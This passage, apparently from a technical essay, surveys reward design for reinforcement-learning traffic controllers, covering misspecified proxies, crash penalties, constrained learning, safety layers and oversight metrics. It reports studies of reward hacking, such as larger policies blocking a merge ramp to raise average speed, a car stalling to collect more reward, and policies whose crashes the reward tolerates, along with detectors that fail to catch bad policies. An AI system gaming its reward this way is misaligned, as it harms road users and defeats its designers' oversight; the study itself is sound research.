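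A follow-up, *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), measures policies by both outflow and average speed. Average speed indicates how long a typical driver takes to cross the simulated road. It is useful alongside outflow because a controller that raised speed by closing the entrance would score poorly on outflow.

Outflow can be a good measure but hard to learn from. Cui and colleagues also simulated a simplified, single-lane version of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with more than 5 kilometres of road after the merge. At 17 m/s, a car takes five minutes to cover that distance, so an action at the merge affects the reward some 600 steps later. A policy trained on outflow over the whole road got 367 vehicles an hour through, against 937 for human driving. It admitted only a quarter as many vehicles as human driving did, though its average speed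 was higher, at 19.6 m/s against 16.3.

The policy scored poorly even on the metric it was rewarded for, so this was a training failure rather than reward hacking. A policy trained with the outflow reward on the small merge did work when applied only to cars in a window around the large road's junction, raising outflow to 1,017.

### Larger policies that stop merging

The same fault can stay hidden until the policy becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on a faulty proxy and scored them on a separate "true" reward. In a simulated merge, the true reward favoured short commutes and little acceleration, and the proxy replaced commute time with average velocity.

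The researchers mainly varied the size of the neural network policies, changing the number of adjustable parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. Smaller networks learned to let the automated car merge, which slowed the main road slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. The many cars on the main road then didn't have to make room for merging cars, so average velocity rose, but the average commute became much longer because some people were stuck on the ramp.

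As the neural network grew, the true reward stayed reasonable up to some size, then dropped suddenly while the proxy rose sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. A designer who tested the velocity reward on a small network would have seen sensible merging and had little reason to expect a larger one to block the ramp.

They tested four faulty proxies for traffic, including the velocity one:

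- A reward that penalised acceleration too lightly did no harm.
- A reward that penalised lane changes too lightly led to a sudden drop in true reward.
- Replacing commute time with velocity led to a sudden drop.
- Measuring velocity only near the merge also led to a sudden drop. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

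Another five proxies came from simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward, and four of those declines were sudden. Flawed proxies therefore didn't always fail in these simulations, but three of the four traffic proxies did, which is a poor record.

Besides changing the policy's size, Pan and colleagues varied its capability in the traffic simulation by rounding the controller's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps allowed more precise control but lowered the true reward. The proxy reward stayed about the same, so the decline couldn't be detected from the proxy alone.

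Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward is not enough to screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation over 30 runs, both for a policy at the start of training and for the one that scored highest on the proxy. In most cases it was strongly positive, and hacking still happened. The exception was the velocity proxy, whose correlation with the true reward was negative, so the check would have flagged it.

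However, it would have done so only on the right traffic. *Correlated Proxies* reports a clear positive correlation between average speed and a true reward for short commutes in the same kind of merge, under a standard model of human driving. The two findings are compatible because people rarely stop on a ramp and stay there, so in human traffic a faster road usually means shorter commutes. A correlation calculated from that traffic is weak evidence about policies that drive differently.

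Pan and colleagues next asked whether one could catch a bad policy without measuring the true reward. They supplied a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable, and built detectors that compared its behaviour with that of an unknown policy. Every ten steps, a detector calculated the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the unknown policy's current situation. One detector used a distance called the Jensen-Shannon divergence and averaged it over the run. A large average was supposed to indicate a bad policy.

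The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. On the velocity proxy, the mean Jensen-Shannon detector scored 52.7%. The test set contained 7 bad policies and 16 acceptable ones, so this score corresponds to ranking 59 of the 112 possible pairs correctly.

The same detector scored 74.6% when the proxy measured velocity only near the merge, and 81.0% and 88.9% on two traffic cases with wrong weights. A detector based on the range of a different distance scored 71.4% on the velocity proxy but only 57.1% on the near-merge one. No detector was reliable across all the cases. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had removed every policy they couldn't clearly label good or bad.

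A likely reason for the weak results is that any change in behaviour from the trusted policy increases the distance, even an improvement such as smoother merging. Where operators can measure door-to-door times, even for a sample of trips, those times are a much better way to find a blocked ramp. Comparing behaviour with a trusted policy makes more sense as an early warning before those times are available.

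### Staying close to ordinary driving

Behavioural distance may be more useful during training than afterwards. *Correlated Proxies* defines hacking relative to a base policy, which for traffic is the model of human driving. A proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. By this definition, average speed on the merge is a reasonable proxy that stops being one under optimisation.

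The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the proxy return for visiting situations that the base policy seldom visits:

proxy return − λ√χ²

Here λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. χ² is the average ratio of new to old frequency across all combinations of situation and action, weighted by the new frequencies, minus 1.

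The χ² penalty is large when a policy makes rare behaviour much more common. Suppose that, under human driving, 0.1% of visits involve a car standing on the ramp with room to merge. If a new policy doubles that to 0.2%, χ² is only 0.001, but if it raises it to 10%, χ² is 9.8. A penalty on the policy's choice of actions alone can miss such a shift, because small changes in a car's actions at each step can add up to a large change in where it ends up.

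*Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound that explains why this works. If one measures gains in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, the true return is certain to improve when

gain in proxy return > √(1 − r²) × √χ²

With r = 0.8, the first factor is 0.6. The policy that raised standing cars to 10% would need a proxy gain of 1.9 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement, while the one that only doubled them would need a gain of about 0.02. If the correlation were weaker, the same change in behaviour would require a larger gain.

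In the traffic experiment, the true reward was the negative of total commute time. Expressed as a cost in thousands, the median results over five training runs were:

| Training method | Commute cost |
|---|---|
| Base policy (human driving model) | 2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | 57.38 |
| Average speed, penalty on actions alone (χ²) | 1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty on situations and actions (χ²) | 1.15 |
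| Trained directly on commute time | 0.93 |

Rewarding speed without a penalty gave a commute-time score 25 times that of human driving (lower is better). With the recommended penalty, the score was half that of human driving, and the improvement was 84% of that achieved by training on commute time itself. Penalising actions alone achieved 73%, so in traffic most of the benefit came from staying near human driving in some form. The choice of penalty still mattered in some cases. A χ² penalty on situations alone barely improved on the base policy, and a version using KL divergence, another common distance, varied so much between training runs that its median is not very informative.

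The researchers produced these figures by trying a range of strengths for each penalty and reporting the one with the best true reward. A designer who wants to do the same needs to measure commute times, which are also needed to estimate r. The method therefore reduces how often designers have to measure the true outcome, but doesn't remove the need. The last row of the table also raises the question of whether designers need the proxy at all, since they could reward commute time directly if a simulator can compute it.

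### Paying travel time in instalments

The usual objection to rewarding travel time is that it is known only at the end of a trip. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) adds that travel time also depends on things a traffic light doesn't affect, such as how fast a car drives on an empty road. Researchers have therefore often rewarded weighted mixtures of queue length, waiting time and other measures. Zheng and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could lead to very different travel times, and that there was no principled way to choose the weights.

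Their alternative is to break travel time into parts that can be charged as they occur. If three cars are standing at a light for one second, that second adds three car-seconds to the total waiting time. Adding up the queue length at every second therefore gives the total time that all cars spend waiting. For N cars that pass a junction during τ (tau) seconds,

average travel time = τ × average queue / N + free-flow time

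where the free-flow time is what a car would need on an empty road with no light. If 60 cars pass in 300 seconds and the queue averages 4, the cars wait 1,200 car-seconds in total, or 20 seconds each. If the approach takes 20 seconds to drive, the average trip takes 40. A controller whose reward is minus the queue length at each step is therefore minimising travel time without having to wait for anyone to finish.

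The equivalence holds only if each car is either standing still or driving at its free speed, the sensors cover the whole queue, and the discount factor is 1, so that a second of waiting is penalized equally whenever it occurs. The first condition fails in real congestion, where many cars crawl. The formula also does not account for how waiting is distributed, so one car waiting 100 seconds counts the same as ten cars waiting 10 seconds each.

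A similar approach works for automated cars. In a version of their merge experiment where each car had its own reward, Cui and colleagues gave every automated car a fixed penalty for each time step it spent on the road, so its total penalty was proportional to its travel time. With that reward alone, outflow was 12% higher than with human driving.

Giving each car the average speed of the traffic at every step had the opposite effect. A car received this reward only until it left, so it could collect more by staying longer. One automated car stopped and let merging traffic pass at full speed. Average speed over the whole run dropped to 1.5 m/s, and outflow fell to 271 vehicles an hour, about 17% of the human level. Adding a bonus for leaving the road raised outflow to 1,745. The best result, 1,797, came from combining the bonus with a reward made up of 80% time penalty and 20% average speed.

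Travel time can be used as a reward once it is split into steps, but the total only counts time after a car enters the measured road. If the controller can delay entry, the total also has to include time spent queuing outside.

### Speed as a reward for traffic signals

Average speed has worked much better as a reward at traffic signals. In *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) simulated a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester, using three and a half months of sensor data to calibrate the simulation. At each decision, the controller either extended the current green light by 0.6 seconds or switched to the other road. They trained ten controllers with each reward and judged every controller by the average time vehicles spent standing still.

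The table gives that time in seconds at three levels of demand. The middle level is about the peak observed at the junction, and the highest is slightly more than the junction can serve.

| Reward or method | 1,714 vehicles/hour | 2,117 vehicles/hour | 2,400 vehicles/hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Total queue, squared | 6.4 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
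| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| No learning: extend green while cars keep coming | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |
| No learning: serve the longest queue | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |

Rewarding speed, scaled by an estimate of demand, gave the lowest waiting times at all three demand levels. Plain average speed did about as well as squared queues at medium demand and better at high demand. The margin over queues is small, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues picked the best of ten controllers for each reward using the same evaluation they reported, which makes all the scores look somewhat better than they should. The difference between speed and throughput is far too large to be explained by this bias.

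The order is almost the reverse of the one on the freeway merge, where rewarding speed reduced the traffic served and rewarding throughput increased it. A likely explanation is that the signal controller doesn't drive any cars and can't keep them from arriving. If it holds one road at red, the cars there accumulate within range of the sensors, and each counts as a zero in the average speed. As in the example with 21 cars, holding a few can raise the average, but holding many lowers it.

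Throughput reveals little about a policy when the junction can serve everyone. If 1,714 vehicles an hour arrive and no queue builds up indefinitely, then 1,714 an hour leave, whether they wait for 6 seconds or 28. On the merge, more vehicles arrived than the road could handle, so a better policy could get more of them through. This can't be the whole explanation, since throughput also did worst at the highest demand. A later study of the same junction suggests that the reward is also harder to learn from because the number of cars served between decisions depends on how long the last green phase took.

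Rewarding stopped time also gave worse results than rewarding speed, which is surprising because the researchers used stopped time to judge the results. They suggest that speed suits the learning method better because it describes only the present, while stopped time contains information about earlier steps. Speed also falls when cars creep forward in a jam, but this slow movement is not counted in stopped time. The learning method may matter too. Its discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions ahead counted for only 11% as much as an immediate one, whereas the argument that queues add up to travel time assumes no discounting. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues caution that their ranking may not carry over to other kinds of learning.

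The best reward need not be the measure closest to the designer's goal. Here, stopped time was more useful as a held-out measure for comparing controllers than as a reward for training them.

### Pedestrians at the same junction

That comparison left out pedestrians. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) added four crossings and tested 30 rewards, each with one part for vehicles and one for pedestrians.

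A reward that penalised vehicle and pedestrian delay with equal weight produced some of the shortest vehicle waits in the study, 6.4 seconds at normal demand, but pedestrians waited an average of 850 seconds. The runs lasted half an hour. If pedestrians arrived evenly over that time and never crossed, their average wait by the end would be 900 seconds. The controller had therefore almost stopped letting pedestrians cross, and their average wait would have been higher in a longer run.

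The reward did include pedestrians, but the vehicle term outweighed the pedestrian term. Giving pedestrians 95% of the weight reduced their average wait to 26 seconds, while vehicles waited an average of 7.9 seconds. Rewards based on speed did better without this adjustment. One combined vehicle speeds with the number of people waiting to cross, and gave average waits of 7.9 seconds for vehicles and 14.8 seconds for pedestrians. Rewarding short queues did almost as well, with average waits of 7.9 and 16.5 seconds.

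An operator who judged these controllers only by vehicle waiting time would have chosen the one that almost never let anyone cross the road. Weights in a reward don't guarantee that every group of road users benefits, so each group needs its own measurement. The longest wait is again more informative than the average.

### Several junctions at once

A reward that works at one junction may not suit a whole town. *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, by Koohy, Stein and colleagues, tests eleven rewards in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, with a separate learning controller at each junction. It compares the results with those of MOVA, a signal-control system that is widely used in the UK and doesn't learn.

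At normal traffic levels, seven of the eleven rewards gave shorter waits than MOVA. The other four were two versions of average speed and two of pressure, the difference between the density of traffic entering a junction and the density leaving it. So speed, the best reward in Greater Manchester, was among the worst in Ingolstadt. Rewards that included waiting time performed better, and Koohy and colleagues report that these rewards also made the traffic reaching neighbouring junctions more predictable.

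They tentatively suggest that this happens because each controller keeps changing the traffic that its neighbours receive. If a junction upstream releases few cars, speeds downstream change for reasons unrelated to the downstream light, and its controller can't learn which of its actions helped. The two studies also used different networks and training settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having several junctions. They do show that a ranking of rewards from one site needs retesting at the next.

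Koohy and colleagues also ran into a problem with using travel time as a check. Normal traffic didn't fill the network enough for a thorough test, so they increased it by half. They didn't go further because the simulator's results leave out any car that hasn't arrived when the run ends, which makes a bad controller look better than it is. Suppose one controller gets 80 of 100 cars to their destinations in 5 minutes and leaves the other 20 stuck, for an average travel time of 5 minutes. Another gets the same 80 there in 5 minutes and the remaining 20 in 20 minutes. Its average is 8 minutes, which is a worse score even though every car arrived.

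Average travel time understates delay if it leaves out trips that are unfinished when the run ends. Counting each of those trips at the time it has taken so far reduces the error, but still understates the delay of anyone who is stuck at that point. Reporting the number of unfinished trips next to the average shows how many trips this affects.

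## Collisions and episode length

A policy can shorten journeys and still cause crashes, so designers have to decide how training should treat a crash. Many driving simulations end the episode when one happens, which penalizes the crash if the remaining steps would have increased the return and rewards it if they would have reduced the return.

### How ending an episode changes the reward

Suppose traffic averages 20 m/s, the target is 25 m/s, and the reward is just minus the difference, or −5 per step. Over an hour of 18,000 steps, a policy that never crashes collects −90,000, while one that ends the episode by crashing at the tenth step collects −50, so training favours the policy that crashes.

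The constant v_des in the Project Flow reward reverses this, so that completing the hour scores higher than crashing early. It adds 25 to every step, which raises the reward per step from −5 to 20. The total reward is then 360,000 for the full hour and 200 for the early crash.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a robot arm to reach past pillars, and penalizes it at every step for the time taken and the remaining distance. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, the version without an extra safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. This was probably because colliding ended the penalties early, though learning may have failed for some other reason. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars with a small penalty per step.

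The size of a separate crash penalty has to fit the penalties for the other ways an episode can end. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 1 + v from a driving system's reward for a collision at v m/s, 10 for taking too long to make progress, and at least 20 for straying more than 3.5 metres from its lane. Counting only these penalties, a car stuck behind an obstacle loses less by hitting it at 5 m/s (6) than by waiting for the timeout (10). A car also loses less by hitting something at 15 m/s (16) than by swerving more than 3.5 metres from its lane to avoid it (at least 20).

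When each step has a positive reward, ending the episode at a crash can penalize the crash too heavily. Standard training treats the collision as final, so the learner loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) call this a hidden collision penalty, since it appears nowhere in the reward formula. They trained a one-tenth-scale car that backs away from the wall by itself and drives on. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 20 steps per second, a three-second recovery reduces the value of later rewards by about 6%, whereas ending the episode removes all of it. Once they counted only the actual recovery time against the car, it learned to drive faster, both in simulation and on a real track.

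A freeway crash is much harder to recover from than a bump against a duct hose, so the hidden penalty is more likely to be too small on the freeway. The penalty also depends on how well the policy is doing, so it is weakest in traffic jams, where this controller is supposed to work. A crash halfway through the hour forfeits 180,000 in reward when traffic moves at 20 m/s but only 45,000 at 5 m/s.

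### What the Project Flow reward allows

How many crashes would an extra 1 m/s be worth? Suppose that traffic at 20 m/s never crashes, that a faster policy reaches 21 m/s, and that its crashes are spread evenly over the hour. An episode with a crash then lasts half an hour on average. If p is the share of episodes that end in a crash, and one ignores discounting and the headway penalty, the two policies have equal returns when

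21 × (1 − p/2) = 20, which gives p = 9.5%

The faster policy scores higher as long as fewer than 9.5% of episodes end in a crash, which is about one crash for every ten hours of traffic on 800 metres of road. In a jam, going from 5 to 6 m/s raises the score even if a third of the episodes end in a crash.

The result depends on the constant. If the constant were 100 instead of 25, the rewards at 20 and 21 m/s would be 95 and 96, and the break-even rate would fall to 2.1%. Project Flow sets the constant equal to the target speed, which keeps the formula simple but has nothing to do with how bad a crash is.

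A crash near the time limit barely reduces the return. Crashing 59 minutes into the hour loses a sixtieth of it, while driving at 21 m/s instead of 20 adds a twentieth. A policy that drove at 21 m/s and always crashed in the last 2 minutes and 50 seconds would still outscore a crash-free policy at 20 m/s. The controller in the sketch doesn't observe the time, so it can't learn to be careless only at the end. Some training code also treats the time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so a late crash loses about as much reward as an early one.

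Discounting makes things considerably worse. With the sketch's discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 20 at every future step adds up to 20 / (1 − 0.999) = 20,000, as much as 1,000 undiscounted steps. A crash can therefore cost no more than 200 seconds' worth of driving, however much of the hour remains. If q is a constant risk of crashing at each step, the break-even point is approximately

21 / (0.001 + q) = 20 / 0.001, which gives q = 0.00005

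That is one crash every 67 minutes, enough to cut short 59% of the episodes.

Project Flow's headway penalty adds little protection. Five automated cars following at half a second, which is 10 metres at 20 m/s, lose a total of 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per step, and an extra 0.25 m/s of average speed offsets that. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses the same one-second threshold and also rewards speed in metres per second, but its penalty follows a quarter circle, gentle near one second and very steep near zero. A car following at half a second loses 13.4 per step under that penalty, compared with 0.05 in Project Flow.

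The calculated crash rate, at which the reward stops discouraging crashes, is much too high for a public road. A trained policy would not necessarily crash that often. Smoother traffic may well be both faster and safer, in which case there is no tradeoff between speed and safety.

### Crash rates implied by published rewards

Project Flow is not unusual in this. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors for information the papers left out. They propose eight sanity checks for a reward:

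- Does it contain reward shaping, that is, guidance on how to behave rather than a measurement of outcomes, without a guarantee that this is harmless?
- Does it rank two drives in the opposite order to the one nearly everyone would choose?
- Does it accept more risk than people would?
- Do trained policies exploit a loophole in it?
- Does it omit an outcome that matters?
- Does it count the same outcome twice?
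- Did the designers tune it by trial and error until the policy looked good?
- Is the published description of the task incomplete?

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and one that fails any of the last four may have one. Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly contained shaping. An example is a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a driver from moving away from someone who is driving erratically.

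For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. The most extreme case is the reward from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. By their reconstruction, a car gains 1 for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 for a total wreck. Crashing after 500 metres scores 501, compared with 0 for staying parked.

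The Project Flow reward has a similar flaw. It gives a higher score to half an hour of driving at 20 m/s that ends in a crash than to a full hour at 9 m/s without one.

The two remaining rewards ranked parking above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked what risk of a crash would make driving and parking equally good. They call this the indifference point. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and standing still until time runs out −1. If p is now the probability of success, driving and parking are equal when

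0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 0.835

That is about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward favours driving even with a crash every 110 metres.

The other reward, from LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine, with a result of one crash per 1.02 km. (The appendix gives the return for its crash as −516, apparently by mistake, since the result follows from −2,342.) Knox and colleagues estimate that this rate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The estimate is rough, and the whole calculation depends on assumed path lengths and speeds, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

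These rewards date from 2017 to 2020, but the test gives a similar result for a newer one. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the episode continue after a collision. With these values, three successful trips offset four that end in a collision short of the goal. A car that hits another once but still reaches the goal scores 0.25.

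Designers use such lenient penalties because a policy crashes constantly early in training, and a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. A traffic controller might similarly learn to keep cars slow or out of the area. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves.

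They also suggest finding the true value by expressing every part of the reward in money. Suppose 2,000 vehicles an hour use the 800 metres of freeway. Driving at 21 m/s instead of 20 saves them about one hour in total, which offsets up to 0.095 crashes in the undiscounted reward. One crash therefore counts the same as 11 hours of drivers' time, or $220 at $20 an hour. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so even if only one crash in a thousand killed someone, the deaths alone would cost $11,600 per crash.

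### Episode length as a check

Gilbert and colleagues list episode length as an oversight metric, but the constant in the reward adds up to 25 times the episode length over each episode, so training already optimises it. Episode length therefore can't serve as an independent check.

Episode length would be a weak safety check even if the reward left it out. The time limit caps it at 18,000, so policies that differ in safety can all score close to the maximum. If 9.5% of episodes end in a crash, the average length can still be 95% of the maximum, which looks acceptable. A light scrape ends an episode as immediately as a pile-up does, and a near miss doesn't shorten it.

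In other driving tasks, a short episode may even be a good result. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists conditions that end an episode in the CARLA simulator, including reaching the destination, driving far above the speed limit, getting stuck, and making no progress in training for many episodes. Episode length therefore can't be interpreted unless the logs record why each episode ended.

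The simulator may also prevent the crashes that the metric is supposed to reveal. According to the documentation of SUMO, one of the traffic simulators that Flow connects to, users must switch off its safety checks to cause collisions by commanding unsafe speeds. By default, a vehicle can't exceed the speed that its car-following model calculates to be safe, whatever an outside program requests, according to a passage of the manual quoted in the blog post *TraCI SpeedMode* (2018). A policy could therefore command full acceleration towards a stationary queue and still complete every episode. Designers should check this setting before they draw conclusions from a full-length episode, and log how often the simulator overrides the policy.

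SUMO can also err in the other direction. By default, its collision detection includes a vehicle's minimum gap, so two vehicles can "collide" without touching, as Mirko (2023) explains in *Teleport/safety*, a reply on the SUMO mailing list. One option restricts the count to physical contact. Jakob (2021) warns in *Safety*, another reply on the list, that collisions at junctions may come from errors in the road geometry and that others may come from bugs in the model.

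On a real road, traffic queues behind a crash and drivers upstream brake hard when they reach the queue, so the first crash can cause a second. A simulated episode that ends at the first crash never reaches the second. Operators need measurements they can take both in simulation and on the road. Gilbert and colleagues' sketch only partly meets this need, because any collision or near miss is its most important ground for reviewing the system, but none of its six oversight metrics counts near misses.

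### Crashes per kilometre, time to collision and hard braking

The obvious replacement is the number of crashes per kilometre driven, counting the distance of every vehicle on the road. Dividing by distance matters because a controller that admits 20% fewer cars will probably have fewer crashes per hour without being any safer. Crashes per kilometre is the only measure in the table based on actual crashes. The others are surrogate safety measures, which are used in place of crash counts because dangerous situations are much more common than crashes.

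| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | Steps until the first simulated crash | Severity, near misses, later crashes |
| Crashes per kilometre | Crashes ÷ distance driven by all vehicles | Near misses, and severity unless recorded separately |
| Headway | Gap ÷ own speed | A fast approach from further away |
| Time to collision | Gap ÷ closing speed | Tailgating at equal speeds |
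| Hard braking | Decelerations above a threshold | Crashes without braking, and the reason for the braking |

Crashes are so rare that a useful estimate of their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Knox and colleagues discuss a related measure, the miles per disengagement that California requires companies testing automated cars to report. A disengagement is a moment when the safety driver takes over or the automation switches off. A cautious safety driver takes over early, which lowers the miles per disengagement and raises the miles per collision, so the two measures are more informative together. Neither accounts for how difficult the driving was.

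Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speed. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer it to headway because a small time to collision calls for an immediate response, while a small headway may not. A car that is 40 metres from a stationary queue and approaching at 20 m/s has a headway of two seconds, so the Project Flow penalty is zero. Its time to collision is also two seconds, and it has to brake at 5 m/s² straight away to stop in time.

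Two cars driving 10 metres apart at a steady 20 m/s show the opposite problem. Time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing, but the second driver has only half a second to react if the first one brakes. Drivers brake often in stop-and-go freeway traffic, so operators should record both time to collision and the time gap between cars.

Hard braking is easy to log on real cars, and the ring experiments already counted it per vehicle and kilometre. Penalising it in the reward is risky. Abouelazm and colleagues found two published rewards that do this and point out that it may conflict with safety, since hard braking sometimes prevents a crash. Hard braking works better as an oversight metric, particularly when the count includes the human drivers behind the automated cars, because a controller that cuts into small gaps may never brake hard itself but will make others do so.

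A car that drives very slowly can score well on all the surrogates, because it keeps a long headway and seldom needs to brake, but it becomes a moving bottleneck. Jiang and colleagues noticed this weakness in their own design. A good safety score therefore means little without a measure of the traffic served.

### Limits and safety layers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, asks its readers to explain why a large penalty for collisions is not the same as a safety constraint. The arithmetic above suggests that a policy can offset a fixed penalty by gaining enough speed, so it may still earn more reward overall despite the collisions. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on harm, and training finds the penalty needed to meet it.

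Constrained reinforcement learning does this by giving the learner a second number at each step, the cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the goal is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The usual method turns this into a single score,

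J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost and is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which tends to go up when the policy exceeds the limit and down when it doesn't.

One of the textbook's exercises gives two policies and a cost limit of 8. The first policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pick the first, which breaks the limit. The second has the higher combined score only when λ exceeds 20/7, or about 2.9. A designer guessing a fixed penalty could easily have chosen 2, which would still favor the first policy.

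The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so training involves violations, which are tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy can meet it by being very safe on most days and still be dangerous in fog. *Feasible Actor Critic*, described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), addresses the averaging problem by learning a separate multiplier λ for each situation.

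*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows a collision limit of zero but caps the penalty weight λ. Once λ reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty, which enough reward can outweigh.

The limited quantity may also be an estimate. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) limits the collision risk predicted by a learned model, and a policy can stay within that limit while its real risk is higher. Meeting a limit at one site is also weak evidence that a policy will meet it at another. *DRIVE* (2025) reports how often policies violated a collision constraint on two tracks from a dataset of recorded traffic. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for training under such limits, had no violations on the first track and 3.45% on the second, where the other three methods had between 3.28% and 3.83%.

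A safety layer instead sits between the policy and the vehicle and corrects individual actions. The layer described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* predicts an action's cost with a linear formula and chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's output. Suppose the current cost is 0.3, each m/s² of acceleration adds 0.2, and the cost limit is 0.5. If the policy outputs 2 m/s², the predicted cost is 0.7, so the layer commands 1 m/s² instead.

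Another kind of layer limits how quickly a safety margin may shrink. In an exercise from the same textbook, the margin may lose at most a fifth of its value per step, so a margin of 0.5 can fall to 0.4, then to 0.32, but never reach zero. The hand-designed controller on the ring similarly lowered its commanded speed as the gap closed.

Safety layers are the better choice for collisions because they act before the harm happens, while a limit on the average suits a metric like total delay. But a safety layer depends on accurate predictions, and it complicates both training and oversight. If the layer replaces hard acceleration with gentle acceleration, the learner needs to know which action the vehicle actually took, or it will attribute the results to hard acceleration. The layer may also be the only reason the crash count is low, in which case how often it steps in is a more useful measure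 of the policy than how often the vehicle crashes.

### Whether a policy settles at its limit

If λ falls whenever the policy is below the limit, the penalty for crashes shrinks until a policy that crashes more scores higher. Where extra risk brings extra reward, training should therefore end close to the limit, with some noise. With the textbook's two policies, for example, a controller that used the first in three episodes out of seven and the second in the other four would have an average cost of 8, exactly at the limit, and a return of 78.6, compared with 70 for the safe policy alone.

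The operators then learn very little from the limited metric. A skilful policy and a clumsy one both score 8, so the score mostly confirms that the training method worked. λ is more informative, since it measures how much return the policy would gain from one more unit of allowed cost. When λ is high, the policy has a strong incentive to exceed the limit, and the operators should look harder for harm that the cost doesn't count.

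This doesn't happen if the limit never binds. Smoothing traffic, as the controller on the ring did, might by itself keep hard braking far below its limit. Then λ drops to zero, and the metric remains nearly as informative as one that training ignored.

On the freeway, designers could base the limit on existing traffic, which the Project Flow sketch already uses as its standard of performance. They could require that dangerously short times to collision be no more frequent per kilometre than before the controller was deployed, and use a safety layer to keep each automated car from closing in too fast. They would then keep hard braking by nearby human drivers, and crashes on the road itself, out of training. If the frequency of short times to collision stays at the limit while hard braking increases, the policy is probably creating a kind of risk that the limit doesn't cover.

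## Assigning the remaining metrics to reward, limit or oversight

A freeway operator can measure far more than flow and crashes, and every extra metric needs a role. Assigning roles only to the available metrics misses any outcome that nobody measures. The Project Flow sketch, for example, has no metric for traffic on the residential streets near the junction, where navigation apps send drivers looking for shortcuts. Yet Gilbert and colleagues justify reinforcement learning partly by the hope that it will relieve those streets.

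### Two measurements for each outcome

Designers can avoid such gaps by writing down the outcomes first and then finding at least two measurements for each. They can reward or limit one measurement and keep the other out of training. For the CA-24 exit, the list might look like this:

| Outcome | Measurement for training | Measurement to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Short journeys | Vehicles leaving the road | Door-to-door times for a sample of trips |
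| No crashes | Time to collision | Crashes per kilometre, hard braking by human drivers |
| Smooth traffic | Spread of speeds in the simulation | Spread of speeds from roadside sensors |
| No group waits too long | Queue at each entrance | Longest delay, by entrance and type of vehicle |
| Quiet residential streets | None | Vehicle counts, residents' complaints |

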